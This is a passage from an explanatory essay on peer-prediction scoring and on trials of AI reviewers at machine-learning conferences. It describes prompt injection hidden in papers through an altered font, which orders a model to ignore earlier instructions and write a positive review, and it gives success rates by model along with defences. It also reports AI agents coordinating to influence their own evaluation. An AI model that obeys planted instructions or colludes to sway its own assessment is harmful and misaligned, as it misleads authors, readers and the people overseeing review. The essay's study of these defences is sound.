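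$$1-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = 1-p(1-p)-(p-q)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it takes nothing off the reviewer's score when *q* equals *p*. In the example, an honest report of "bad" scores 0.751 on average, compared with 0.720 for a false report of "good".

A more symmetrical case makes the incentives easier to see. Papers are good half the time, and each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time. After a good impression, the chance that the other reviewer had one too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A report of "good" therefore becomes a 68% forecast, and a report of "bad" becomes a 32% forecast. If the other reviewer is honest, someone with a good impression can expect the following:

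| Report | Score if the other says "good" (68%) | Score if the other says "bad" (32%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" (honest) | 0.898 | 0.538 | 0.782 |
| "Bad" (dishonest) | 0.538 | 0.898 | 0.653 |

A reviewer who guesses without reading the paper earns 0.718 points on average. The organiser sets the cash value of a point. At £1,600 a point, reading the paper and reporting honestly earns about £104 more than guessing, and misreporting an impression costs the reviewer about £207. A rival who had read the paper and stood to gain less than £207 from its rejection would do best to report honestly.

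At that rate an honest reviewer would earn about £1,250 per paper. The organiser could deduct £1,100 from every payment without changing the incentives, which would leave an average of about £150. But a reviewer whose report differed from the other reviewer's would owe £240. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit in advance, so that reviewers can't avoid paying what they owe.

All this assumes that the other reviewer is honest. If both always say "good", each forecast is 68% and the other reviewer always confirms it, so each earns 0.898 without reading anything, more than the 0.782 from honest work. Neither gains by breaking the agreement alone, because saying "bad" would earn only 0.538.

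Even a suspicion of collusion can undermine honesty. Suppose a reviewer with a bad impression thinks the other reviewer is honest with probability *h* and otherwise always says "good". The other reviewer then says "good" with probability 1 − 0.68*h*. The first reviewer does better by saying "bad" only if this probability is below one-half, which requires *h* to be above about 74%.

Miller and colleagues suggest choosing at random, after the reports are in, which reviewers to compare. The organiser could also look for suspicious patterns and send some papers to an outside expert. Funding each reviewer's payment from other reviewers would stop the group as a whole from making money by colluding, though reviewers could still avoid reading the papers by all saying "good".

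Peer prediction can also punish an honest reviewer for noticing more than others. Suppose a reviewer finds a subtle error in a proof and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other reviewer missed it and will say "good". In the symmetrical case, an honest "bad" then earns 0.610 on average and a false "good" earns 0.826. Miller and colleagues recognise that reviewers may know something extra about what others will say, and suggest asking them to report that knowledge separately. A simpler solution for an error in a proof is to have an area chair, who can check the error once somebody points it out, reward the reviewer for finding it, whatever the other reviewer said.

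## Peer review with AI authors and reviewers

Submissions to ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The number of qualified reviewers has not kept up, and AI agents can now write papers faster than people can read them. Several conferences have therefore let AI help with reviewing, and four of them have published detailed results.

### Four trials

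In the most cautious trial, AI commented on the reviews and people reviewed the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked these for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, then privately sent suggestions to the reviewer.

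Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. In a blind comparison of old and new versions, two researchers preferred the new one 89% of the time, though Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews whose writers followed most of the advice. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviews in the group selected to receive suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in that group and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial measured clarity and engagement, so it doesn't show whether the reviewers' criticisms became more accurate.

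AAAI-26, another AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one labelled AI review. These reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each cost less than $1. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt more on minor issues. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Participation was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from AI, so the ratings may partly reflect people's attitudes to AI.

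Biswas and colleagues also tested the AAAI system on 783 copies of published papers, in each of which a language model had planted one error. The system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a simple prompt asking for a review. It did best on errors in the evaluation and in technical correctness, finding about 76% of each, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 45%. No human reviewers took the test, and errors that one model invents may be easier for another to find than researchers' real mistakes.

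At the Agents4Science conference in October 2025, AI agents were the main authors and the first reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

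The three models had the same instructions, but GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3 and Gemini's averaged 4.2. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the human expert's by 0.9 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini praised one paper as groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human expert suspected that the paper reported only the positive results. These figures don't measure how many good papers the models rejected, because the experts saw only papers that the models had scored highly.

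The largest trial, at ICML 2026, compared a complete ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed AI use and moved a random 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the two groups' average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. A second comparison, between randomly assigned reviewers of the same 940 papers, also found no difference in scores.

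The result is stronger evidence about the policies than about AI, because many reviewers ignored them. In an anonymous survey, 23% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 37% of those under the permissive policy admitted to a use it prohibited. Detection software classified as human-written only 52% of the reviews of papers under the ban and 37% of the reviews of other papers. Such software is unreliable, but its results support the survey's finding that the ban reduced AI use without ending it.

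### Whether the criticisms are correct

Agreement with human reviewers is a weak test of an AI reviewer, because the human committees at NeurIPS often disagreed with each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
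|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but chose more important points. The format may have helped them, because they could make at most five criticisms, while people had no limit and averaged about nine. The AI reviewers' mistakes came mostly from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of long supplementary files or treating a small problem as a serious one. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct.

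This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but it still rests on expert opinion. None of these studies checked whether the papers' claims later held up.

### Instructions hidden in a paper

A language model receives both the paper and the request to review it as text, and may follow instructions that the author has put in the paper. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this with an altered font. A person saw a harmless copyright notice on the page, while software that extracted the text got an order to ignore earlier instructions and write only a positive review.

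They tried the trick on 12 models with 898 papers from three past conferences. The table shows how often it raised a paper's score to at least 8 out of 10 when the same model had scored the clean version below 8. Each range spans the results for the three conferences.

| Model | Papers raised to 8 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63–69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–8% |
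| GPT-5.4 | 0.3–5% |

GPT-5.4 rarely gave any paper an 8, which makes it look more resistant on this measure. But the hidden text raised its score at all in only 7–13% of cases, so it seems much harder to manipulate than Gemini 3 Flash.

Authors have tried to influence AI reviewers outside the laboratory. A scanner at the Agents4Science conference found two papers with instructions aimed at the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

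Warning an AI reviewer about hidden instructions is a poor defence. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) reports that a warning cut the attack's success rate by at most 5 percentage points and lowered the scores of clean papers by 2.8 to 4.1 points. The warning and the attack are both text in the model's input, so an attacker can override the warning. A separate detector that screened papers for hidden instructions caught most attacks without affecting reviews of clean papers.

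*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) recommends comparing the text visible on the page with the text that software extracts. This would expose the altered font, because the visible copyright notice would not match the extracted instruction. But the survey also describes a detection prompt that caught many hidden instructions until attackers were allowed to adapt to it. Scanning for hidden instructions also fails when a paper contains none and instead sways the model through its visible wording and presentation.

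ICML used the same weakness to catch reviewers who broke its ban. Each paper under the ban contained a hidden instruction telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review, chosen at random from about 170,000. The conference found both phrases in about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offending reviewers. The chance of even one false match was about 1 in 10,000. But the check misses anyone who deletes the phrases or whose model ignores the instruction, and far more reviewers admitted in the survey to using AI than were caught.

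### Whether models favour AI-written papers

In a simulation reported in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of papers written by people. The reviewers may have favored writing similar to their own, and they may also have responded to real differences between the papers.

At first sight, real conferences show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, using word frequencies to estimate where authors and reviewers had used AI. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI scored papers written without AI 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers written with AI 0.63 points higher. The extra 0.38 points looks like favouritism.

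The extra points disappeared once Sharma and colleagues accounted for paper quality. Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 70% of AI-assisted papers are weak, compared with 30% of the others, AI-assisted papers gain 0.7 points on average and the others gain 0.3. This 0.4-point gap arises even though the reviewers treat papers of equal quality alike.

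Sharma and colleagues mostly studied people who had some help from AI, so their result doesn't show the same for models that review alone. When they had a model write whole reviews, its scores hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, cites audits in which AI reviewers inflated the scores of AI-written papers, rewarded confident overclaiming and marked down papers that disclosed risks. An author could exploit these flaws without hiding anything.

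Keeping a person involved appears to help, since human reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the model alone, though that comparison was not a randomised trial. Removing authors' names would leave an AI writing style in place, and an instruction to grade fairly worked on only one of the two coding agents that Betley and colleagues tested. An organiser could at least measure the bias by having different models reword the same paper and checking whether its score changes.

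### How many reviewers three models are worth

Several reviews from one model may add little to the first, because copies of a model tend to make the same errors, as they did in Begin and colleagues' prediction market. Using models from different companies should help, and the study of *Nature*-family papers gives some idea of how much.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of these pairs, and two human reviewers in 3%. Part of the gap comes from the length of the reviews. If two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match (25%), but if they make the same nine points, only 9 of 81 match (11%).

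Another of their measures avoids this problem. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points in a human review, and three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising any given point, two would be expected to raise

$$1-(1-0.27)^2\approx47\%$$

and three would raise 61%. By this measure, the three models were worth about two independent reviewers. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some points are easier to notice than others, and even independent reviewers would overlap on the easy ones.

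Reviewers who recognise good papers ought to agree, so correlated scores don't by themselves show that AI reviewers share errors. The three models at Agents4Science gave scores with an average correlation of 0.48, and the human scores that Cortes and Lawrence analysed imply a similar correlation of about 0.5.

An AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as a second human did (26%). Authors should therefore receive nearly as many distinct criticisms if a model replaces one of three human reviewers, but only about half as many if it replaces all three.

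### Törnberg's rules for research agents

These trials added AI to procedures designed for people. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that autonomous research agents need different procedures because operators can copy or replace them, and because their professional reputations may mean little. According to Törnberg, the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident coordinated to influence their own evaluation, so a journal can't assume that agents will judge one another independently. Four of the proposed rules concern reviewing.

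**Operators earn the right to submit by reviewing.** An adequate review earns credits, and a submission uses them up in proportion to the reviewing it needs. If each paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, an operator that submits 1,000 papers has to supply 3,000 reviews. Opening a new account brings no advantage, because it starts with no credits.

It is hard to decide what counts as an adequate review. At AAAI's price, 3,000 AI reviews would cost less than $3,000, but they might all be worthless. Törnberg recognises that operators may write superficial reviews or collude, and suggests having others review the reviews. A journal could also slip in papers with planted errors, as Biswas and colleagues did, and give no credit to reviewers who miss too many. This would test reviewers' work without relying on their names, although agents might learn to recognise the planted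 papers.

**Reviewers record their judgments before they see anyone else's, as they do at NeurIPS.** This keeps them from echoing one another. It can't prevent models with the same training from making identical mistakes, or reviewers from secretly agreeing to approve everything. Such an agreement also defeats peer prediction.

**Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families.** Different operators are less likely to have a stake in the same paper. Using several model families reduces shared errors, though the three companies' models in the *Nature* study still overlapped considerably. The journal also has to know which model wrote each review, and an operator may lie about that unless the hardware or the model's provider can confirm it.

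**Publication is provisional.** A published paper's record would show whether its claims still stand. If a later study refuted a result, the journal would link the correction to every paper that had built on that result. Agents can build on one another's work so quickly that an uncorrected error could spread through hundreds of papers before a person noticed. Törnberg would reward replications and successful challenges as well as new research, because otherwise nobody has much reason to look for errors.

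*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists falsifiability among the properties that would make an AI agent trustworthy as a source of knowledge. A journal could test for this by requiring each paper to state what result would refute its main claim. Challengers would then know what to look for, and authors could not redefine the claim afterwards.

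Törnberg has built and runs a journal called MoltJournal that puts these ideas into practice. Agents submit and review work through a software interface, the rules are in a machine-readable document, and a public log records what happens. Each contribution lists the model behind it, but the operator remains accountable when the agent changes. Törnberg reports no results from the journal, so there is no evidence yet that its rules catch more errors. Törnberg proposes to test this by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, which is hardly possible with human scientists.

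### Claims that anyone can check

Readers can accept some claims without trusting the author or the reviewer. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result is the same whether the author is a famous mathematician or an anonymous agent with a history of fraud. A hidden instruction to approve the proof would have no effect, because the program only applies fixed rules of logic. Readers still have to trust the proof assistant, but thousands of people can inspect and use the same one.

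*Autonomous Research Agents* contrasts this kind of independent check with the automated reviewers built into many AI science systems. Such a reviewer is part of the system whose work it judges, and may miss the same errors.

Code offers a weaker version of the same protection. If an agent publishes its data and program, anyone can rerun the program to check whether it produces the reported numbers, which catches calculation errors and invented results. Some criticisms can be checked the same way. One AI reviewer in the *Nature* study warned that a paper's program for simulating molecules could fail on certain inputs, and said it had reproduced the failure. An editor can run the same test without knowing anything about the reviewer, though it takes an expert to say whether such inputs would occur in practice.

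Software can also partly check references. At Agents4Science, it searched the web for every cited work and flagged at least one problem reference in more than half of the submissions. A search can show that a cited paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

A proof assistant cannot check whether the author proved the right statement. Suppose a company publishes a checked proof that its signalling software never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. If the formal statement assumes that only one train is running, the proof is valid but useless. A formula may also not mean what a reader expects. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the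 proof.

Rerunning code can't show that the data are real. An agent could invent 500 patients, calculate their average blood pressure correctly and publish the data and code. A hospital's digital signature would show that the records came from the hospital, but readers would then have to trust the hospital. A new trial with different patients would test the claim without relying on the original data, but it could take years.

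No program can settle whether a result matters. Judging significance was also the AAAI system's weak point. It missed more than half of the planted errors about significance, and survey respondents' most common written complaint was that it judged novelty and importance poorly. Törnberg would have journals publish any result that meets the standard of evidence and judge its significance separately. Agents could then publish thousands of correct theorems a week, and readers would still need somebody to judge which ones are worth reading.
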